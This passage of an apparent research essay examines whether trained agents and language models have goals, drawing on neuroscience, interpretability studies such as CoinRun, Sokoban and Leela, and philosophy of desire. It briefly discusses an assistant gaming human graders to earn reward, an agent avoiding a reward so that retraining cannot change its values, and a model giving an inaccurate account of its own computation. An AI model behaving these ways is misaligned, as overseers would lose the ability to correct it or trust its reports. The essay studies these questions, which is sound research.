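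Intelligence therefore serves a drive imperfectly. A rat plans partly from an old record of what the drink was worth, instead of always checking how thirsty it is now. It can be thirsty and know which lever brings a drink, yet press no harder.

### Byrnes's two-part brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed a theory of how fixed drives connect with learned knowledge. In *Two subsystems* (last revised in January 2026), part of his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex and amygdala, and learns everything from scratch. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* compares it to an artificial neural network that starts with random settings. The Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem,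 is mostly hardwired. It contains the innate reactions and supplies the reward signals that guide learning, much as the optimal rewards in Singh and colleagues' experiments guided each new agent.

The right learned pattern of activity in the cortex has to set off the right innate reaction, but genes cannot specify that pattern in advance. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2026) gives the example of a woman who has just been insulted by a colleague. The pattern that represents the insult in her cortex depends on the language she speaks and the people she knows. To her innate circuits, everything she has learned is a huge store of unlabelled data.

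In Byrnes's account, the brainstem has its own crude visual detectors and can direct attention and change how fast other parts of the brain learn. Circuits in the amygdala make predictions, then adjust when the brainstem supplies the right answer a moment later. Together, these mechanisms can attach a label to a learned pattern that had none.

Salt appetite shows how this might work. When a squirt of salt water touches the rat's tongue, innate wiring in the brainstem registers salt. Just before that signal arrives, the predicting circuits receive the cortex's pattern of activity for the lever and its sound. After fifty repetitions, the pattern alone makes them predict salt. The Steering Subsystem uses an innate rule to combine this prediction with hormonal signals about how much salt the body has. Predicted salt produces disgust when the body has plenty and attraction when it is short, so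 the lever becomes attractive as soon as the hormones signal a shortage. The innate circuits need no information about levers, and the cortex doesn't have to work out that the body needs salt.

On Byrnes's account, the same machinery also evaluates plans. When a man thinks of going out for noodles, the thought is a pattern in his cortex, and his predicting circuits respond to it somewhat as they would to real noodles. If his Steering Subsystem responds favourably, the thought tends to persist and lead to action. Byrnes argues that all human desires, even the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from innate drives.

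He also doubts that the brain distinguishes deeply between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means. If the Steering Subsystem approves of a thought, the computation looks the same in both cases. This would provide a mechanism for Lorenz's view of Plato's money-loving appetite, since the Steering Subsystem could come to approve of the thought of money alone. Even if the drive is crude, the wants that grow from it include a good deal of learned strategy.

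Balleine's rats are harder to explain. If the Steering Subsystem evaluated the thought of pressing according to current hunger, the hungry rats should have pressed more without tasting the food. But Byrnes's circuits predict only a fraction of a second ahead. The last action before a drink might bring the taste to mind strongly enough for the innate rule to apply, while an earlier action depends on a stored value. That would fit the different results for the chain and the lever, but the explanation was devised to fit known results, so it needs a separate test.

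### Does the agent want the reward?

An animal keeps its drives for life, but a trained network usually receives rewards only during training, so any goals it has afterwards must already be stored in its weights. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that people who assume the network's goal is to get reward misunderstand what reward does.

Turner argues that reward is not the optimisation target. A reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. Suppose an agent is learning to leave a maze. Turning right earns a reward when the exit is on the right, but not when a wall is there, so training strengthens computations that distinguish exits from walls. The agent may come to want exits without thinking about reward or representing where the computer's memory records it.

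Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, builds a general account of motivation from this idea. A shard is a learned tendency to bring about a certain kind of result, and it becomes active in situations like those in which rewards produced it. An agent might have one shard for reaching exits and another for getting fruit, and its behaviour would depend on which one the situation activates. A capable agent might make plans that serve several shards at once. This is close to Carlsmith's messy goal-directedness, but shard theory also includes an explanation of how the mess arises.

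The salt rats are hard for a simple version of the theory to explain, because they approached the lever even though their entire experience of it had been unpleasant. A defender could answer, as Byrnes's model suggests, that innate circuits immediately supplied a new evaluation. That seems right, but it also makes animals an imperfect guide to networks that have no such circuits after training.

Turner's critics think a capable learner may still come to aim at reward. Suppose people train an assistant by rewarding answers that look correct to them. An assistant that works out which answer will earn the reward will do as well on most questions as one that tries to be correct, and better whenever the graders make a mistake. If training favours whatever scores higher, it should gradually favour the assistant that aims at reward, provided that assistant understands enough about the world to predict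 the graders.

Turner uses Alexander's own example, evolution, to reply that selecting for something does not guarantee a creature that pursues it. He also points out that an agent influences what it learns from. In his example, a thoughtful agent that has always received a reward of 1 for reaching a raspberry enters a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If it cares about raspberries and understands that taking the blueberry would retrain it to seek blueberries, it has a reason to stay away. By staying away, it never receives the larger reward, so training doesn't change what it wants. People sometimes avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason.

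One critic objects that an agent clever enough to predict its own retraining could also predict the reward of 100, and would pursue it. EfficientZero, a program that learns to predict rewards and uses those predictions to plan, would presumably take the blueberry. A defender of Turner can answer that predicting a reward is different from pursuing it. How an agent acts on its predictions depends on its value function, which in this case was shaped by raspberries. But this answer works only for some designs. A program like EfficientZero uses predicted rewards to correct its value function, so it might soon stop preferring raspberries.

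The example of the graders is harder for Turner than the blueberry, because graders make mistakes in ordinary training, and the agent can learn that a wrong answer can earn reward without seeking out an unusual experience. Even so, an agent that wanted to please graders, or simply to sound convincing, would give the same rewarded answers as one that wanted high reward. Turner is therefore right that the score, as with the red doors, does not show which of these motives training has strengthened. Wanting reward is still one of the serious candidates, as his critics say, and it is a better one the more often training rewards something other than the intended task.

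### Weakness of will

If training builds reflexes first and a planner later, the two may conflict. Scott Alexander predicts in *Willpower, Human and Machine* that future AI systems might therefore suffer from weakness of will. He starts from a picture of himself as the part of his mind that makes long-term plans and then struggles with instincts such as the urge to binge on Doritos, though he is unsure how true this picture is.

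Alexander predicts that an AI system will first learn quick tricks for doing its task, and that some of these will later combine into a planner. At first the planner will be worse than the tricks at most things, so the system will learn to rely mostly on the tricks. As the planner improves, the system should rely on it more. But training may stop before this shift is complete, leaving situations in which the system uses a trick even though its planner has found something better. Such a system would be less single-minded than the ones in many stories about dangerous AI, although Alexander expects single-minded systems eventually.

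The experiments on rats offer some indirect support. Burton and Balleine conclude that habits and goal-directed actions come from separate processes, which sometimes cooperate and sometimes compete. In the experiment with two actions, rats that had become ill did the second action less but kept doing the first, even though it was useless without the second.

The rat evidence gives less support to Alexander's expectation that more training will favour the planner. In the study by Iguchi et al., the rats with the most training were among those that ignored the change in the food's value. Practice on an unchanging task may strengthen a habit and reduce the planner's influence. Alexander's expectation is more plausible for a system that trains on many different tasks, because variety favours search.

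A rat that keeps pulling a useless chain also differs from Leontius, since nothing shows that it thinks it ought to stop. To find weakness of will in a machine, researchers would have to show that its planner had identified the better action and that the system then did something else. Otherwise, the system may have been mistaken about which action was better.

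## What do tests on trained networks show?

An observer can see what an agent does but has to infer what it wants and how it decides. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone can never separate the two. They were studying how machines could learn what people want by watching them, but the proof applies equally to people who watch machines. Researchers have therefore also looked inside trained networks for goals and plans, and altered what they found to see whether the behaviour changed.

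### One walk read three ways

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function R, which gives a number to every action in every state, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π. They use "planner" broadly, for everything that lies between what an agent wants and what it does, including its mistakes and biases. A planner and a reward function fit the agent's behaviour if

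$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One example is a planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it receives.

Suppose an agent starts in state 1 of the corridor described earlier and walks right until it reaches state 3. One observer thinks it wants only to be in state 3 and its planner works out the route. Another thinks it wants each step to the right for its own sake, so the goal already contains the route and the planner only has to pick the action with the highest immediate reward. A third thinks it wants nothing and its planner produces steps to the right out of habit. All three predict every step correctly, but they disagree about where the strategy is. A fourth observer could even claim that the agent hates state 3 but always ends up there because it plans as badly as possible.

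When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. A short program can work out the policy from any planner and reward function that fit it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The second and third observers' accounts are among the simplest available because they need little more than the policy. One adds "reward whatever the policy does", and the other adds "ignore the reward". The fourth observer's account only puts a minus sign in front of the first observer's goal and planner, so it is about as simple as the first.

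These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible account is a single character long. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account of a human is much more complicated than the silly ones. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number raises the price a person will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine. The conjecture is less plausible for a perfect chess player, whose moves all follow from the goal of winning and an exhaustive search. But the silly accounts can use the same short program to generate the moves, so we still can't use simplicity to choose between the accounts.

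People nevertheless agree fairly often about what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that they could not have learned these from observation alone.

One reply is to change the environment, as psychologists do when they devalue a rat's food. At the blocked door in the corridor, an agent that wants state 3 and plans well will turn round, while one that just wants to step right will keep pushing. This is a good test of two accounts that an observer has written down in advance. It cannot eliminate every alternative, because an observer can always say afterwards that the agent also wanted to turn round for its own sake. Earlier work that Armstrong and Mindermann cite shows that an observer who watches an agent in enough environments can identify its reward function, but only by assuming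 that the agent acts optimally, which is already an assumption about the planner.

Looking inside the agent provides a different kind of evidence. In the theorem, a policy is just a record of what the agent does in every state. Agents with the same policy can still differ internally, like the two noughts-and-crosses programs.

### The mouse and the cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either approach can measure goals objectively. They first criticise a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues that goal as well as possible. A mouse that always heads for the cheese in a maze scores highly, unlike one that wanders at random. But if every route leads into a black hole, even a wandering mouse appears to pursue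 the black hole perfectly. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that a more careful definition might exclude such cases.

They have a better objection about how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. It may also want to keep other mice from eating the cheese. An experimenter can test some of these possibilities by swapping the cheese for bread or feeding the mouse beforehand, but there are always finer distinctions left to test. Adding a second mouse makes the goal harder to identify, because each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

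Behavioural tests also can't easily distinguish an agent that doesn't pursue a goal from one that can't achieve it. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues (2025) that is meant to separate the two in language models. It measures the abilities a task requires, uses them to estimate how well the model could do, and compares that estimate with how well it actually does. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, report that the resulting scores differ from ordinary performance and generalise across tasks. The method therefore helps with the problem of ability, but it measures how fully a model uses its abilities for a given goal, which doesn't show whether the goal is blind in any of the four senses. A model that follows a stored routine could get the same score as one that works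 everything out.

Rajcic and Søgaard object to looking inside a system because different systems, or even different parts of one system, may pursue the same goal by entirely different mechanisms. They also argue that a goal may depend partly on things outside the agent. A mouse might reliably seek cheese while being aware only that it is looking for something yellow, which would make its drive partly blind to its object. To support their case, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained another program to tell from a network's settings which task it had learned, and the program did no better than chance.

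This experiment is weak evidence. A network's settings determine everything it does, so if the two groups of networks behave differently, their settings must differ. The result shows only that these programs failed to find the difference, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the programs may have been unsuited to the job. It is also doubtful that a network that sorts points into two groups has a goal. Most of the experiments below examine a network's activity while it is doing a task, which is much easier to interpret than its raw settings. The problem of how finely to describe a goal remains, though, including in one of the best-known experiments on the subject.

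### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent's abilities carry over to a new situation but the goal its designers intended does not.

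An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same problem, an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of levels with a randomly placed coin, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The study suggests that this small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. More varied training helped. Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed the coin far less often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere.

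Langosco and colleagues tested whether the CoinRun agent's behaviour was better described as "move right" or "move to the wall at the end of the level", and the results favoured "move right". But "move right" is hardly a goal that can be separated from the way of pursuing it, since it is already an instruction about what to do. Their formal definition counts behaviour as goal-directed only if assuming that the agent is pursuing some reward predicts the behaviour better than assuming that it is a device following a fixed rule. They made that comparison in a simpler grid world, not in CoinRun, so the CoinRun agent may be blind to its object in the strong sense that it does not represent any end at all.

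The network's two outputs also learned different things: the one that chose actions learned to go right, while the value function learned to value a particular location. An investigator would therefore infer different goals from what the agent did and what it valued. This fits poorly with the idea of a single goal slot that directs everything else.

In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent much like the imaginary one that learned to find red doors. They rewarded it for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out cases where it had to pass through the red line to get there. Its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, and it usually followed colour. The agent at least had an object to head for in this test, but the result doesn't show whether it planned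 a route there.

Their last game is the most relevant to strategy in goals. An agent collected keys and used them to open chests, but only the chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was always worth picking up another key. The researchers then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it could use only half the keys and the delay made its reward worth less. Like Plato's money-loving appetite, it pursued something useful even when it had more than it could use.

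This behaviour looks like a drive that is blind to its origin. Keys mattered in training because they were scarce, and the agent kept pursuing them when they were no longer scarce. But the agent may just have learned to go to the nearest key whenever it saw one, without comparing possible results by how many keys they contained. Under both explanations the agent learned a strategy from the training games, but only under the first did that strategy become a goal.

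### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no built-in planner or model of what its moves would do. The network still played well, and it did better when it had extra time before its first move, which made researchers suspect that it had learned to plan.

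Bush and colleagues looked for plans with probes, simple programs that learn to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, their probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probes predicted these directions far better from the network's activity than from the board alone. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the network had 15 extra rounds of computation, and the routes improved during the wait.

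A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the network's activity. They designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the pattern that meant "never step here" along the short route, and the pattern for a step in the direction of the long route at the start of that route. The researchers counted the intervention as a success if the player then solved the level by the long route.

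| Intervention | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect the player | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same, with random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Redirect a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same, with random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The success rates with random patterns varied widely from one set of patterns to another, but the difference is large, especially in the third layer. The researchers changed the player's route, but it still finished the level by putting the boxes on the targets, so the route was to some degree separable from the goal. They did not try keeping the planning and giving the network a different goal.

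Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a network of the same kind makes its plans. Its internal activity forms a stack of 96 grids, called channels, each with one value for every square of the board. The researchers classified 59 of these as path channels, which hold planned movements. For example, activity at a square in a "right" channel means a box there should go right. Eight other channels mainly mark where the targets are, though some mark boxes or the player.

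The network plans by placing short pieces of path beside the boxes and the targets, then extending them one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, which leaves room for another route. The connections that extend a path encode how each move changes a position. Taufeeque and colleagues used this account to choose which connections to change, and strengthened these by a factor of 1.4. The network then solved a level forty squares wide, although it had trained only on boards ten squares wide.

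The researchers also tested the path channels by erasing the information these carried from one step to the next. The share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Erasing only 37 path channels, chosen at random, still caused a fall of 41.3%. This is good evidence that the network stores its plan in the path channels. But it does not show that the target channels are unimportant, because the network receives the targets as input again at the next step and can refill those channels.

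In this network, then, the record of where the targets are is blind to means, and the network uses other channels to compute how to get a box to a target. But the network is not blind to its object, since it represents the squares where the boxes should end up. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the first picture, in which a separate intelligence serves a simple goal.

Even so, the separation is only partial. The target channels record where the targets are, but the network seems to push boxes onto targets, rather than away from them, because of wiring in the planner that starts a path at each target and extends it backwards. If so, an engineer could move a target and get a new plan at once, but might have to rebuild part of the planner to give the network a different goal. The network's design may also have encouraged this separation, because its internal activity has the same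 grid layout as the game. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar structures in four other networks they trained, but all of them had the same design.

### Look-ahead in Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the neural network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero considers future moves. The engine combines this network with a search through possible lines of play, but the network can also play alone. It then passes a position once through 15 layers of computation and gives each legal move a probability. Look-ahead is unexpected here because a network that answers in a single pass would seem to be a clear case of amortised know-how, with all the work done during training.

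In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to the square h4 and gives checkmate. If the network looks ahead, information about the rook's move ought to affect its choice of the knight move. To test this, the researchers used activation patching, which here meant replacing the network's activity at a single square with its activity from a slightly different position. They chose differences that affected Leela but hardly affected a weaker network, so that the differences would be unlikely to affect a shallow rule of thumb.

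Patching the square where the third move would land, h4 in this puzzle, had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, the average effect was enough to lower the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. Among most other squares, the largest effect in each puzzle was on average only enough to lower it to about 37%. The researchers also found a component that often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers, was enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could also read the third move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

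Jenner and colleagues tested Leela only on difficult puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not, so they do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network looks ahead to the fifth and even the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though the evidence for the seventh was faint. He also found that the network considers alternatives. When there were two good lines of play and he disrupted the squares involved in one, the network often chose the other.

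Cruz's results do not suggest a single, general reasoning engine. The component that carries information back from the third move matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. In puzzles where every move goes to a different square, no single component of this kind has much effect. Some components also behave differently when checkmate is near. But the network seems to handle the third, fifth and seventh moves in similar ways, which would be surprising if it had only memorised particular tactics.

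A network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the network would have played the winning move if stopped at some earlier layer, but its final choice was a different move. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these "forgotten" puzzles, the look-ahead was still working, and probes could recover the third move with up to 79% accuracy.

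The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaced the right move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned a preference for safe play. To test this, they altered layer 13's activity so that the network gave less weight to avoiding the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 that it had previously missed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

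This comes close to the weakness of will that Scott Alexander predicted, because the look-ahead had found the better move but the network chose another. The network has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, that output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the chosen move. However, the researchers got those ratings by giving the network the two resulting positions as input, so it may not have had them when it chose.

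The network was not trained to choose the wrong move. It learns to imitate the results of Leela's search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average. They think the preference for safety is sensible in ordinary games, where most sacrifices are presumably bad, but that the network also applies it to puzzles where it is not.

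The preference looks partly blind to reasons, since it persists when the network's own look-ahead counts against it. It isn't completely blind, because the full engine usually finds the right move if it has enough time to search. But some of the improvement may have another explanation. With the same change, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The change may therefore have made the network bolder in general, which puzzles tend to reward, instead of simply removing something that was blocking a finished calculation.

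The researchers could weaken the network's caution while leaving its look-ahead useful, so the two are separable. But this caution reflects knowledge of chess, so it is not a blind drive. A safe king usually helps to win, and the preference for one is itself a condensed strategy, much like the thirst penalty that Singh and colleagues found. These experiments identify moves and preferences inside Leela's network, but not a separate goal of winning that those preferences serve.

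### A language model and a useless key

A language model often receives its goal in words, so a test has to distinguish what the user asked for from anything the model learned in training. Some researchers read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and have reported goals that differ from its instructions. Rajcic and Søgaard object that such readings depend heavily on the reader's judgement, and that a staged situation may not resemble real use. Arghal and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using a simple task with a known best answer and examining the model's internal activity as well as its behaviour.

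Researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a text map of a maze and asked it to move to a goal square, one step at a time. It did worse in larger and more cluttered mazes. But rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference to its performance. This is evidence against the model merely favouring certain directions, as the CoinRun agent did.

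The researchers then added a key and a locked door. When the model needed the key to reach the goal, it fetched the key and succeeded every time. Removing the door made the key useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its suboptimal steps, 75% moved towards the key. In another maze, two routes to the goal were equally short and one of them had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without a key.

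Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. If they are right, the model has something like the key-collecting agent's drive, a strategy from training that still has some influence when it no longer serves a purpose. The drive would be only weakly blind to its origin, since the model ignored the key in most runs without a door. However, the prompt explained what keys and doors were for, so the model might reasonably have inferred that the key mattered. In that case, the mistake would be about the task and not a sign that the model wanted keys. Removing the explanation, or stating plainly that the key has no use, would test this.

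The researchers found a rough map of the maze inside the model. Using the model's activity just before it began to reason, a probe could identify what was on each square with about 70% accuracy. The probe nearly always marked the goal's true position as a goal, but often marked neighbouring squares as well. Even in the largest mazes, its best guess at the goal's position was on average less than two squares out. The model therefore does not seem to pursue its goal blindly, though it may have only a rough idea of where the goal is.

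The map also helps to separate bad planning from bad information. Arghal and colleagues checked the model's wrong steps against the map the probe had recovered, and found that on average 57.9% of those steps would have been right if the map had been accurate. Much of the time, then, the model may have been pursuing the goal with a poor map, even though its behaviour alone might have suggested that it wasn't pursuing the goal. But many different steps can look sensible on a blurred map, and the probe may have introduced some of the map's errors.

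A probe of the same activity could predict the model's first step 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. For plans of five steps or more, the probe did better with the activity from before the reasoning, but it still got all five steps right only 7.3% of the time. The map also became harder to decode after the model had reasoned. The researchers think reasoning shifts the model's activity away from the layout of the maze and towards the next step. If so, the model's goal and plan do not stay in fixed places, unlike the targets and paths in the Sokoban network.

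It is also unclear whether the model uses the information where the probes found it. When the researchers replaced that activity in one layer with activity from a maze with a different goal or starting position for the model, it still chose the same step. Its choice changed only when they replaced activity in all the layers at once, either at the text of the maze or immediately before the answer. Replacing that much is close to showing the model a different maze. A probe can find the goal square, but the researchers have not yet found a part of the model that they can change to give it a different goal.

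## Which philosophical accounts of motivation fit artificial agents?

A language model that fetches a useless key may want the key, or it may have misunderstood the maze. Better experiments would help to decide, but the answer also depends on what wanting is, which philosophers disagree about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) notes that they have counted wanting water, preferring mangoes to peaches, craving gin and aiming at world conquest all as desires. A theory that starts from thirst tends to make desire look more like a blind drive, and less like a strategy, than one that starts from world conquest.

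### A disposition to act

The most common theories tie desire to action. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Donald Davidson explained an action by a favourable attitude and a belief. A man flips a switch because he wants the room lit and believes that the switch will light it. Davidson held that the attitude and belief must also cause the action. The man might like the idea of waking his flatmate and know that the light will do it, but not flip the switch for that reason. Davidson thought that only a causal link could distinguish the reason someone acted on from a reason he merely had.

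Michael Smith, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), defined belief and desire by how they respond to evidence. Suppose a woman believes that her bicycle is in the shed, and then sees that the shed is empty. Her belief tends to disappear. If she instead wants the bicycle to be in the shed, her desire remains when she sees the empty shed, and she is disposed to put the bicycle back. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. As PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* explains, the function of beliefs is to match the world, and that of desires is to get the world to match them.

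A desire of this sort can be blind to means, since beliefs supply the means. The Sokoban network described earlier fits the definition fairly well, because it usually got the boxes to the targets even when researchers changed its route. The CoinRun agent is a doubtful case, because its running to the right doesn't seem to depend on any belief about what running will achieve.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein find that the best evidence for goals in language models comes from coding agents, which are language models with access to tools such as file systems and code editors. These agents break a task into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. It is natural to describe them as wanting to meet the user's specification. The main evidence against this view is that a small change in the wording of a request can greatly change a model's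 behaviour, which makes it hard to see the behaviour as many means to one end. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

Warren Quinn, in *Putting Rationality in its Place* (1993), argued that a disposition to act is not enough to give someone a reason to act. He imagined being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off, but not in order to hear music, news or anything else. He thought this state would not give him even a weak reason to turn on a radio. On his view, a desire can make an action sensible only if the person sees something good in what he is after.

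Smith can accept much of this. His definition covers what moves people, and he treats what justifies their actions as a separate question, so he can say that the man has a desire but no good reason to act on it. But the example shows how little the definition requires. The agent that kept collecting keys after it had more than it could use may be in the same position as this man.

The difference matters to philosophers who think that getting what one wants is good for one. Many of them don't want to count the satisfaction of a compulsion, so they say that only "genuine" desires contribute to welfare. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* notes that if a genuine desire must have some connection with conscious experience, a system without experience could have desires and still have no welfare. In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies holds that to want something is to be disposed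 to take pleasure in imagining it. On this view, Quinn's man would have no desire to turn on radios unless he enjoys the thought, and a machine that feels nothing would have no desires at all, however well it plans.

### Anscombe's question

In *Intention* (1957), G. E. M. Anscombe imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. We ask what he wants it for, and if he says he wants it for nothing and sees nothing desirable about it, we stop understanding him. Anscombe would have asked the man with the radios what he was turning them on for.

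Anscombe held that an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason and not merely a cause. In her main example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water tank, and fills the tank because the water is poisoned and he wants to kill the people in the house. He knows all this without observing himself. The description of what he is doing includes the means, so an intention of this kind is never blind to means, although the push Quinn describes can be.

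Anscombe allowed that animals have intentions they cannot express, so a game-playing network's inability to express intentions doesn't show that it has none. An observer can say that the Sokoban-playing network pushes a box left in order to get it round a wall. But the network appears to lack any knowledge of this means-end order that it could use for anything besides making its next move.

A language model can answer "Why?" at length, but its answer may have little to do with what it did. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, how it had added two numbers. It said that it had carried the one, as children learn to do at school. Inside the network, one group of components had estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people can't report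 how their brains retrieve seven times eight either. But a person who says that she carried the one is claiming to have done it on purpose, and the model hadn't carried the one at all.

Anscombe also describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists have butter but the man bought margarine, the shopper's mistake is in what he bought and the detective's is in what he wrote. The model's account of its addition was like the detective's list, and it was inaccurate. When a coding agent writes that it will run the tests to find the broken function, runs them, and goes back after noticing that it skipped one, its plan works like the shopper's list. Present systems come closest to meeting Anscombe's condition in cases like this.

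### Drives, preferences and bee dances

Kim Sterelny, a philosopher of biology, distinguishes drives from preferences in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). A drive is an inner signal, such as thirst, that registers the state of the body and triggers fairly fixed responses. A preference represents a state of the world as one to bring about, which the animal can use in planning. An animal with few needs and few ways of meeting them can manage with drives. Drives work less well when there are many possible goals and many routes to each, or when a useful action, such as making a tool, meets no immediate need.

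David Spurrett, in *The Descent of Preferences* (2021), argues that preferences are useful for a more basic reason. An animal that can do many things, which differ in the effort they take and the benefits they bring, has to divide its time and energy among them. It can do this efficiently by representing the value of each option in a form that allows comparison. So preferences should be useful even to animals far from capable of elaborate planning, if they have enough competing options to justify the resources needed to represent values. Spurrett grants that no animal represents values this way completely or consistently.

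Spurrett and Sterelny would classify a simple Q-learner differently. Its table of estimates is almost exactly what Spurrett means by preferences, but it can't use the table to plan, so it has nothing that Sterelny would call a preference. A language-model agent can take a new goal stated in words and start to work out how to reach it, so Sterelny's account fits it well, at least for goals that appear in its instructions.

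Spurrett's argument doesn't remove the difference between a need and a want. Butlin (2017), in *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, uses experiments in which hungry rats don't press a lever harder for a food until they have tasted it while hungry. If hunger were the desire for food, the rats should have pressed harder as soon as they were hungry.

Ruth Millikan describes something simpler than a drive served by beliefs or a preference open to planning. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), she argues that some signals describe the world and direct behaviour at the same time. A honeybee's dance shows other bees where the nectar is and sends them there. A hen's food call tells her chicks there is food and brings them to it. A bee that follows the dance doesn't need to combine a belief about the nectar's location with a desire for nectar, because a single representation both informs and directs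 it.

Millikan thinks such representations came first, because a creature with separate beliefs and desires also needs a way to combine them. But a creature that has only such representations can't use the information in them for anything else. If the flowers became poisonous, the dance could still only send a bee to them, while a bee with a separate belief about their location could use it to stay away.

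This is the best philosophical model of a goal fused with know-how, and trained networks seem to contain examples. The key-collecting agent may have represented a visible key as "key there, get it", without separating the fact from the command. Similarly, the path channels in the Sokoban network both record a box's route and help to send it that way. The network's target channels mostly just describe, so the same system contains both arrangements. The fused kind isn't always stupid. A bee dance gives accurate directions, although it is blind to reasons and the bee may have no idea why nectar matters.

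### Reward

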